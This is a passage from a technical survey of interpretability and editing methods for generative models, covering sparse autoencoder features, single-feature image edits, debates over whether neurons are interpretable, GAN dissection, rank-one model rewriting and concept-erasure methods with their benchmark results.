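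Collecting more questions is unlikely to solve the problem. For most of the 36 sets, a vector built from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so a vector can be stable and still steer badly. Changing the prompts didn't solve it either. The thesis compares seven prompt formats, with and without instructions, worked examples or a supplied answer. Their vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

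## Features that are active on ordinary data

In steering experiments, researchers usually perturb a model along a direction first and then try to work out what the direction means. With sparse autoencoders, they can start by looking at the real images or sentences that activate a feature, guess what it represents, and then perturb the model to check the guess.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

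A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an internal state h into a long list of activations s, one for each feature, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from that list. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, define the two parts as

$$s = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b))\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, s + b$$

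ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned vector of constants, so the rebuilt state ĥ is b plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Engineers train both parts without labels to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Other designs replace TopK with a penalty for large or numerous activations.

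Suppose a state has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let k be 1 and b be zero, and let the encoder use the same three vectors as its weights. The state (3, 4) gives activations of 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals (3, 4). The state (1, 6) gives activations of 1, 6 and 5.4. TopK keeps only the 6, so the decoder returns (0, 6) and gets the first number wrong by 1.

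In a real autoencoder, the encoder's weights for a feature usually differ from the decoder's direction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. If dogs add (1, 0) to the state and grass adds (1, 1), the weights (1, −1) detect dogs well, since dogs score 1 and grass scores 0. But adding (1, −1) to a state would add the dog direction twice and subtract the grass direction once. For this reason, researchers normally steer with the decoder's direction.

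The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be used to predict the effect of adding its direction. If they all show palm trees, adding the direction should put palm trees into a picture that has none, whereas there is no reason to expect damage or fallback output to match the examples. The recorded activations also show how far ordinary states extend along the direction, which helps an experimenter choose a steering strength that keeps the state near the data manifold.

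### Adding features to part of a picture

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of the diffusion model SDXL that can make a picture in one denoising step. Eleven of its transformer blocks take the prompt as input, and each adds an update to the vectors at every point of a grid laid over the picture. Surkov and colleagues picked the four blocks with the greatest effect and recorded their updates for 1.5 million prompts. With 256 grid points per picture, each block supplied 384 million training vectors. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with up to 160 active at any grid point.

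Since every grid point has its own vector, an experimenter can add a feature to one region and leave the rest alone:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij} f$$

Here ΔD_ij is the block's update at row i and column j, f is the feature's direction, and A_ij is the steering strength at that point, which is zero outside the chosen region.

To measure the effect, Surkov and colleagues ran the model twice from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a cute little pig and a cute little bunny. A segmentation program outlined the animal in each picture. They found the features that were more active inside one outline than the other, added them to the second run, and subtracted that run's own features. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, for the same amount of overall change, this brought the picture closer to the desired prompt than transferring neurons or whole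 activations did. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved to another spot instead.

This links a feature's activity to its effect, because the features active in a picture of a pig also make another picture more pig-like. The evidence about any single feature is weaker, since the edits often changed many features at once. As the edits changed more features, their results approached those of transferring the whole activation, which already worked well.

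The dictionaries also worked in SDXL itself without retraining, but only after an adjustment. SDXL amplifies the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature to both predictions, the effects weakened each other, so they added it to the prediction with the prompt and subtracted it from the one without. An experimenter who missed this could wrongly conclude that a working direction has no effect.

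Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of denoising in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used programs to outline and name the objects in each finished picture, then gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active region overlapped the outline enough. They could roughly predict where objects would appear from the features active during the first step, although the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable yet. They had not perturbed the model, so neither damage nor fallback output can explain this result.

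They then tried to control the layout. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple features in the bottom-right quarter of the picture and set them to zero elsewhere. Early in denoising, such interventions put objects in the intended places, but later they failed to do so. Interventions in the middle could still change the style without disturbing the composition, while those at the end changed only fine texture. So a failed perturbation is evidence against a direction only at the denoising steps the experimenter tested.

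The automatic labels are less useful for finding unnamed concepts, because every label is the name of an object. A feature for some quality of light would get the label of whatever object the light usually falls on, or no label.

### Editing with a single feature

An edit that uses one feature is a stricter test of what that feature represents. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers, across five layers, three autoencoder designs and five ways of preparing the data. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, and averaged their vectors from SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text. For a request such as "red dress", they then chose the feature whose patches fit it best. The chosen feature could easily represent dresses of any colour, so they also tried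 subtracting the vector for "dress" from the request's vector. This improved the average result for every autoencoder they used for steering.

Their benchmark has 1,000 cases: 100 target appearances in ten contexts each. In each case, they added the selected feature to the target object and used separate models to measure how much better the object matched the request and how much the rest of the picture changed. For comparison, they used a dense reference, which is the full difference between the model's states for the original prompt and for a prompt describing the edited picture.

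| | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dense reference's gain, average dictionary | 79% | 69% | 82% |
| Share of the dense reference's gain, best dictionary | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Change elsewhere, dense reference | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Change elsewhere, single feature | 0.153–0.176 | 0.047–0.056 | 0.230–0.255 |
| Change elsewhere, rewritten prompt | 0.393 | 0.290 | 0.421 |

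One direction out of thousands recovered most of the change that the dense reference produced, and it disturbed the rest of the picture far less than rewriting the prompt did. But in both SANA models, it achieved less of the edit and disturbed the rest of the picture slightly more than the dense reference did.

The percentages are somewhat inflated. Xu, Zhang and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the highest score in each case, and keeping the best of several attempts can make even a useless direction seem to help a little. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results, so if it misidentifies red dresses, for example, the error could affect both steps in the same way. Testing randomly chosen features, with strengths chosen the same way, would show how much of the gain comes from the procedure.

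In one example, doubling the strength of a feature for "red dress" from 0.15 to 0.30 did not make the dress match the request any better, but it nearly doubled the change outside the dress. An experimenter who scored only the dress would have seen no further effect and missed the change elsewhere. The third test, smooth growth with strength, therefore needs to measure the rest of the picture as well as the concept.

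### Features that are easy to see and hard to label

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for 1.4 million photographs. The image generator Kandinsky 2.2 can draw a picture from such a vector, so Daujotas could change one feature and look at the result. About 58,000 of the 163,840 features were ever active. Some responded to golden retrievers or image borders, and others to more abstract properties, such as whether an image contained two of something.

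Daujotas added features to one standard picture, at 7.5 times the highest activation in the data, to make their effects easy to compare. A human judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 features had a clear effect. The language model Gemini labeled the features, and a reviewer rated 63% of the labels for another 200 features as good or great. If both samples are representative, at least a quarter of the features had a clear effect but no good label.

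Many of these may be failures of the labeller. Gemini labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but a reader of the post found that it seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses, a pattern that is easy to describe.

A follow-up with 5 million more varied images gives a better reason to expect unnamed concepts. It clustered similar features that were active in the same picture and steered each cluster as a unit. Many clusters had an obvious visual meaning but were hard to label precisely in words. This is an impression from looking through examples. It also concerns directions in CLIP's vectors, which the generator receives as input, so it doesn't show that the generator's internal states contain them.

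A more objective approach is to ask whether pictures explain a feature better than words do. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this on features from two image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors. They gave the model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two similar photographs, and asked which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. For the encoder DINOv3, the accuracies were:

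| Explanation | Bird species | Cars | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images that strongly activate the feature | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus images that barely activate it | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, plus images reconstructed with the feature weakened and strengthened | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The same model had written the descriptions after looking at strongly activating images, so the descriptions left out some of what the images conveyed. They left out more for birds and cars, where features concern fine details, than for everyday photographs. Example images might also help just by resembling the test photographs, and a longer description might do better. The experiment therefore shows that these descriptions were incomplete, but it doesn't rule out that a good description exists.

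Properties that nearly always occur together are hard to separate by looking at the examples that activate a feature, but changing the feature can show which of them it controls. The feature in the last row of the table responded to birds with pale tail feathers, but it could equally have been responding to the tail's pose, its prominence or the bird being in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the feature and reconstructed the picture, the tail turned white.

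### How often a concept occurs in real and generated images

With an autoencoder, researchers can also count how often a pattern occurs without having to name it first. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that are much rarer or much more common in generated images than in natural ones. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection on which all four of their generators had been trained, and had each generator make a picture from every caption. An autoencoder with 32,000 features then measured both sets. The score for feature k is

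$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{mean activation in generated images} - \text{mean activation in natural images}\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally active in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

The generators suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. They exaggerated others, such as palm trees, wooden backgrounds and shadows under animals, which they tended to draw as nearly solid black. All four generators suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them, and rare concepts generally had larger errors than common ones.

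Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated closely with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.82), but only loosely with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). All four generators were trained on the same dataset, so the data alone can't explain which concepts a generator underrepresents.

This method can help with the fifth test, confirmation from outside the model. If a perturbation gives many pictures the same strange quality, a researcher can check whether the features that quality activates are also active in natural photographs. A pattern that is common in generated images but almost absent from natural ones is more likely to be an artifact of the generator, perhaps a fallback output, than a concept learned from data.

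The 32,000 features come from DINOv2, a separate image encoder, so the method can't detect anything DINOv2 doesn't represent. The scores also reflect only what a generator draws from ordinary captions. A generator might represent a suppressed concept internally and still not draw it. Park and colleagues, for example, could steer models toward small blue circles before a plain prompt could produce them.

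### Interpretable features in untrained networks

The main objection to the fourth test is that features can look meaningful even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it. It then received passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature had been active on those words.

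In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because they still give the same word a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and "the word *bank*" is an easy description to write and check.

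Activity on ordinary data can therefore show that a pattern exists in the input without showing that the model learned it. Heap and colleagues partly solve this problem by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. In trained models, but not in random ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. A feature that is active for many different expressions of one idea is better evidence of learning than one active for a single word, even if the single-word feature fits its description well.

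In a random network, a feature's examples also can't predict the effect of a perturbation, because the network has no competent output to steer. The objection from random networks is therefore strongest against studies that report only descriptions and activations.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each state by adding about 20 of them. An autoencoder with 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity should ideally recover all 3,200 directions.

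When all the directions were equally common, an autoencoder with a strict TopK rule recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about two thirds of the variation in the states. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. All four designs explained 71% of the variation.

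This is discouraging for anyone looking for unnamed concepts, since a concept people have never needed to name may well be rare. It also shows that rebuilding states accurately is poor evidence of having found the right directions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme case in a real image model, where an autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variation using only 1.5% of its features.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts frozen at random values. In their main comparison, these frozen autoencoders scored close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

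The closest matches often come from the "soft-frozen" version, in which each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Soft-frozen features could therefore align with real concepts about thirty times as strongly as random directions typically do.

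The fully frozen versions are better controls, as long as each is compared on the ability it randomises. Freezing the encoder randomises what a feature detects. Only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas normal features averaged 0.90. Freezing the decoder randomises what a feature adds to the state, and that version scored 0.57 to 0.62 for editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a normal autoencoder. Training therefore improves both abilities, but by less than many people would have guessed.

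Even with the right control, the concept-detection test poorly separates frozen encoders (0.65) from normal ones (0.70). It uses whichever feature best predicts the concept, and with 73,728 to choose from, some will fit by luck. Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize the tests, not autoencoders, and recommend routine comparisons with frozen versions. These comparisons would complement random-direction controls such as the one Danilov and colleagues used for their selected features in Gemma.

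### Dictionaries that change with the seed and the size

Even a feature that passes these comparisons might not appear in a retrained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Leask and colleagues, who concluded that autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, as Skierś and colleagues found with "monster", and the method provides no way to determine the right size.

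Bohacek and colleagues responded to this problem by requiring every feature direction in their autoencoder's dictionary to be a weighted average of real data points. This stops directions from drifting to arbitrary places that depend on the random seed, which makes the results more reproducible. But a stable dictionary can still be wrong, for instance if it blends two concepts in the same way in every training run.

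For a single candidate concept, a simpler precaution is to train several autoencoders with different seeds and sizes and check whether a similar direction appears in each. If it does, it probably reflects something in the model's states. A direction that appears in only one autoencoder might still be real, because the autoencoders missed many known directions in the artificial data, but it needs stronger support from other evidence.

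### Features that detect a concept without producing it

A feature can be active whenever a concept is present and still fail to produce that concept when someone adds the feature. Xu, Zhang and colleagues credit this distinction to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that autoencoders are good for steering if one selects the right features. The benchmark AxBench evaluates both detection and steering in language models. Korznikov and colleagues list AxBench among the studies in which autoencoders performed poorly at practical tasks, but *Steering LLMs?* states in its full title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

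Image features show the same gap. Some of the features that Daujotas added to the standard picture, including those for text and fine compression artifacts, left it almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues strengthened or weakened individual features in an image encoder, rebuilt the picture, and ran it through the encoder again. The feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with presumably about 50% for a random change. For features that summarise the whole image, the figure was 87.0% when the researchers steered them through a combination of many local features.

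A feature that detects a concept may fail to produce it for reasons that don't count against the feature. Later layers may not use the direction, the experimenter may have added it at the wrong denoising step, or the concept may need other features to be active at the same time. A failure to steer therefore doesn't invalidate good evidence from the feature's activity, but it leaves open whether the model uses the concept or only carries information about it. The best candidates for coherent concepts are features whose activating examples and steering effects match the same concept.

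### Are neurons the natural directions?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because a network's individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In a transformer, neurons are the hidden values in the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

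*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion in the later layers to flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

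Cammarata similarly claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main role if one counts positive and negative activations separately. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, predictable and concisely describable. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), they sorted the contexts in which each neuron is active by the role it plays there, and most neurons had only one role. Anthropic researchers separately reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

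If these findings hold up, they bear on the rotation problem from the synthetic experiments, where the right set of axes could not be determined from the data. A layer of neurons does have a distinguished set of axes, because the network transforms each neuron's value separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become (0, −1.41), ReLU turns both into zero, and rotating back gives (0, 0). The rotated network computes something different, so the original axes are not arbitrary. The residual stream has no comparable step that acts on each number separately.

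Each neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. That vector is a latent direction, and anyone can look up which ordinary inputs activate the neuron. Finding the vector doesn't require a learned dictionary that changes with the random seed. Neurons would then be the obvious place to start looking for concepts and the obvious comparison for any feature that an autoencoder finds.

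The evidence is still disputed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. The claim about sparsity also rested on one model. Tigges and colleagues could switch off all but the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested in that model on each token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

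inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Each neuron might have a clear meaning and yet a single prediction could depend on too many of them for a person to follow. A concept might also be spread over several neurons, as the weekday circle is spread over two dimensions.

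In image models, the direct comparison so far favours autoencoders. When Surkov and colleagues transferred features in SDXL Turbo, the features outperformed neurons in eight of the nine kinds of edit. But the comparison measured control over the picture, and a group of neurons could be hard to edit with even if each one had a single meaning.

The neurons that Cammarata's percentages leave out may be the most interesting ones for studying unnamed concepts. A neuron counts as easy to interpret when someone can say what it responds to, so one that tracked a coherent pattern with no name could easily be counted as hard to interpret. Researchers could look for neurons whose activity is predicted badly from written descriptions but well, by people or another model, from the examples that activate them most strongly.

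## Editing and removing categories

A feature or neuron that is active wherever a door appears may play no role in generating the door. To test whether it does, researchers disable or rewrite the part of the model that seems to represent doors, generate new images, and compare them with the old ones. Changes in the rest of the picture matter as much as changes in the doors, because they can show what else the model associates with doors.

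### Switching objects on and off

An early example is the work of Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, on GANs trained on photographs of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. The layer they studied most has 512 units, each of which produces a coarse map of how active it is at every place in the picture. A separate program outlines the objects in the finished image. For each unit and each kind of object, they computed

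$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the unit is strongly active and the object is present}}{\text{area where either is true}}$$

and labelled the unit with the object that matched it best. One unit scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint.

Bau and colleagues also switched units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a fixed high value. A program searched for the set of units that made the largest difference to each kind of object. Switching off the same 20 units in every image removed most of the people from conference rooms, and other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. But tables and chairs only shrank, and windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. In some scenes, paintings replaced the missing windows.

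Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has learned which objects are optional in a room, and that chairs in a conference room and windows in a bedroom are not. A simpler possibility is that 20 units were too few to remove these objects, since 65 units matched sofas in another of their GANs.

In the most convincing experiment, Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to pictures of churches by switching on the same 20 units at one spot in each picture. On a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, a door appeared whose size, orientation and material suited the wall. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. Simple damage to the image should have spoiled the sky as readily as the wall, and a default door should have looked much the same everywhere. The result is hard to explain unless the GAN represents doors as a category and has learned where they belong. The 20 units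 can't alone determine whether a door appears or what it looks like, because their values were identical each time. Later layers must fit the door to its surroundings or suppress it, and Bau and colleagues could not explain how.

They also ran a random control, but for visible flaws rather than doors. Switching off 20 units that people had linked to these flaws improved the images, lowering the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left the FID almost unchanged at 43.17, so losing 20 units doesn't by itself damage the images.

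However, the outlining program can only assign labels from its existing categories. One unit responded consistently to white bars across the top and bottom of the image, but the program has no category for such bars and gave the unit no confident label. People agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units in a living-room GAN, and the program confidently labelled only 154 of those. A unit for an unnamed concept would probably be among the 311 units without an agreed word, along with units that represent nothing in particular.

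### Rewriting one rule

Instead of switching units off, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed what a layer does with its input. They treat the layer as an associative memory, a matrix W that turns a key k into a value v. The key describes what is at one location, such as the top of a tower, and the value describes the shapes to draw there. To give the key k\* a new value v\* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the matrix changes from W₀ to

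$$W_1 = W_0 + \frac{(v_* - W_0 k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

where C records how the layer's usual keys are distributed. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which means that it responds to only one direction of the input.

Suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and C is the identity matrix. If W₀ is (2, 5), the key (1, 0) gives 2 and the key (0, 1) gives 5. Changing the value for (1, 0) to 10 makes the matrix (10, 5), and (0, 1) still gives 5. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with (1, 0), now gives 10 instead of 5.2. A side effect like this can show that the network represents two things with overlapping keys. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues found the size of the update by numerical search and used the formula only for its direction.

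An edit to a church generator that replaced domes with spires changed 92% of the dome pixels and scored 0.02 on a measure of change elsewhere in the picture. Retraining all the weights changed only 41% of the dome pixels and scored 0.36. After a similar edit to a kitchen generator, adding windows made tabletops less shiny instead of more.

Another edit made the GAN consistently generate trees growing out of towers. The results look deliberate, but the GAN is unlikely to have seen anything like them in training. The edit shows only that the model can combine what it learned about trees with what it learned about towers. Someone who saw only the edited model's output might mistake tree-towers for a concept it had learned. Searching ordinary data for the pattern would reveal the mistake.

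With this method, the user copies part of one image, pastes it into another, and marks a few places where the same change should happen. Because the method doesn't need a word for the thing it edits, someone could try to edit an unnamed visual category by marking examples of it.

### A category as a mixture of words

A category may also contain visual ingredients that people would never mention. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, looked for such ingredients in Stable Diffusion with a program called Conceptor. It generates 100 images of a concept, adds noise to them, and searches for an artificial word embedding that helps the model remove the noise. The embedding has to be a weighted sum of real vocabulary entries:

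$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

For "a president", the entries with the largest weights in the mixture include the names of American presidents. Removing "Trump" from the mixture behind one picture made the man in it look more like Obama. For "painter", 67 of 100 images depended on at least one famous artist's name, though the prompt named no one. The mixture for "crane" includes "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changes the shape of the construction machine.

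Conceptor's mixture of 50 words seems to miss part of a category. Across 188 concepts, the FID between its images and the original images was 9.8. The FID between two sets of original images was 7.1, which is roughly the best score possible. Chefer and colleagues also optimised an embedding that didn't have to be a mixture of words, and it removed noise from new images more accurately than Conceptor's did. More words may not help, since a mixture of 100 did no better than one of 50 in a test on professions.

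The remainder may contain unnamed concepts, but it also depends on Conceptor's rules for combining words. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, far more than an embedding has dimensions, so a mixture of enough words, with both positive and negative weights, could probably match any embedding exactly. The freely optimised embedding may also have done better because it included details that help remove noise but don't belong to the category.

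A small remainder wouldn't prove that words describe the category either, because an entry's meaning as a word can't always tell us its effect in the mixture. On its own, the entry "link" produces a video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides. To test the remainder directly, one could subtract Conceptor's embedding from the freely optimised one, add the difference to unrelated prompts, and check whether it changes the images consistently.

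### Erasing and switching with one vector

Categories can also be removed or exchanged by simple geometry. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, begin with a difference-of-means vector s, rescaled to length 1. The two standard operations on a state h are

$$\text{erase: } h - \langle h, s\rangle s \qquad\qquad \text{switch: } h - 2\langle h, s\rangle s$$

where ⟨h, s⟩ measures how far h extends along s.

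Take s = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and h = (4, 1, −1). Then ⟨h, s⟩ = (8 + 2 − 1)/3 = 3, so the part of h that lies along s is (2, 2, 1). Subtracting it once gives (2, −1, −2), which is perpendicular to s. Subtracting it twice gives (0, −3, −3), which is the mirror image of h in the plane perpendicular to s and has the same length as h, √18. The formulas work only if s has length 1. If s were twice as long, subtracting once to erase the component of h along that direction would instead change it from 3 to −9.

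Unlike ordinary steering, these operations don't change a state that has no component along s. For states that average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the erasing formula is the smallest change of its kind that stops linear probes from detecting the concept. Real states need rescaling first. Even then, the proof covers only linear probes, so a later layer might still recover the concept nonlinearly.

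Using a reflection to switch horses to motorcycles has the unwanted side effect of also switching motorcycles to horses, because reflecting (0, −3, −3) gives (4, 1, −1) again. In SDXL, when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, the reflection lowered the match between the image and "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9 and raised the match with "horse" from 51.8 to 68.3.

MidSteer avoids this by making the exchange in one direction only. For suitably rescaled states, it computes

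$$h' = h + \frac{\langle h, c_1\rangle}{\lVert c_1\rVert^2}\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the directions in which states vary with the presence of horses and of motorcycles. It replaces the horse part of a state with the same amount of motorcycle, much as concept algebra replaces one part of a diffusion model's score. Horses became motorcycles about as reliably as before, and the score for requested motorcycles stayed at 70.7.

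The same operations work in language models, but failures there are easier to mistake for success. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. At high strength, the plain vector method didn't reduce toxicity, and it lowered the average score for four unrelated concepts, including creativity and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. MidSteer lowered toxicity from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the unrelated concepts intact.

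### Training a model to avoid a concept

A more lasting way to remove a concept is to retrain the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a method, ESD, that needs only the concept's name. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, the program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and has it predict the noise in an image twice, once with the concept as the prompt (ε_c) and once without a prompt (ε_∅). It then trains the edited model to respond to the concept with

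$$\varepsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

where η sets the strength of the erasure. If the two predictions for some pair of numbers are (0.6, 0.1) with the prompt and (0.2, 0.5) without it, their difference is (0.4, −0.4). With η = 1, the target is (−0.2, 0.9).

This is the formula for a negative prompt weight, with w = −η. When prompted for "Van Gogh", the edited model therefore draws roughly the opposite of Van Gogh, in the same sense that Swanson asked for the opposite of a skyline logo. The formula doesn't specify what that opposite should look like.

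A stronger edit removes more of the concept but can harm the images. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same idea to models that generate images token by token. In one such model, Liquid, values of η from 2 to 3 removed much of the concept with little loss of quality. In EMU3-Gen, larger values removed more of the concept but made the images markedly worse.

### What appears instead

When a category is removed, the model can produce a neighbouring category, a generic picture or a damaged picture in its place. When the paintings replaced windows, the substitute came from the GAN itself. In most newer methods, engineers choose the substitute, so which one appears is poor evidence of how the model organises its categories.

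Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, removed concepts from four recent models by editing the layer that carries the prompt from the text encoder to the image generator. They first replaced this layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input by using a few features at a time. Then they found the features that were active for the unwanted words and changed their directions so that together they produce the output for an empty prompt. The other words in the prompt still affect the image.

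A classifier judged how often each category was recognisable before and after removal:

| | SD3.5 | Flux | Infinity-2B | Infinity-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed style | 62.1% → 30.4% | 31.8% → 11.4% | 38.8% → 13.2% | 63.2% → 14.6% |
| Other styles | 62.1% → 67.3% | 31.8% → 36.1% | 38.8% → 39.6% | 63.2% → 63.7% |
| Removed object | 94.3% → 32.0% | 95.3% → 6.8% | 95.6% → 8.8% | 96.4% → 9.8% |
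| Other objects | 94.3% → 93.0% | 95.3% → 96.6% | 95.6% → 84.5% | 96.4% → 95.7% |

The "before" figures are averages over all styles or all objects. They matter because Kumar and colleagues report success as the share of images in which the classifier no longer finds the target. By that measure, an unedited Flux would score 68.2% on styles, because the classifier often misses the style named in the prompt. Removing a style is also unlikely to have made the others easier to recognise, so differences of about five points may mean little. The clearest harm to related categories is in Infinity-2B, where recognition of other objects fell by 11 points.

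*Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced each category with a blend of three similar ones. For example, it mapped the actor Chris Evans to a mixture of Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth. A flexible mapping produced recognisable versions of those actors, but a simpler one, limited to stretching, rotating and shifting the embeddings, produced unfamiliar faces. A model can therefore generate a sharp, believable face that doesn't belong to anyone it learned about, so a clear image at a point between known concepts isn't evidence of another concept there.

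With this method, Seo and colleagues removed 2,072 concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 fictional characters. They then asked 203 people whether each concept was still present and whether the image had kept its quality. For celebrities, the shares answering yes were:

| Method | Removed celebrities still present | Other celebrities still present | Quality kept, other celebrities |
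|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 10% | 69% | 94% |
| CPE | 16% | 54% | 67% |
| UCE | 20% | 28% | 29% |
| SPEED | 22% | 22% | 60% |
| SAFREE | 88% | 90% | 88% |

SPEED, an earlier method, removed 78% of its targets, but it also removed 78% of the celebrities it was meant to keep. This is better described as general damage to pictures of celebrities than as the removal of 949 people. SAFREE, which adjusts each request without changing the model's weights, barely removed anyone, so its 90% score for other celebrities is a rough guide to the highest score one could expect. Measured against that, even the best method lost about a fifth of the celebrities it should have kept. For both styles and characters, that method left 13% of the concepts it was meant to remove and 72% of the others.

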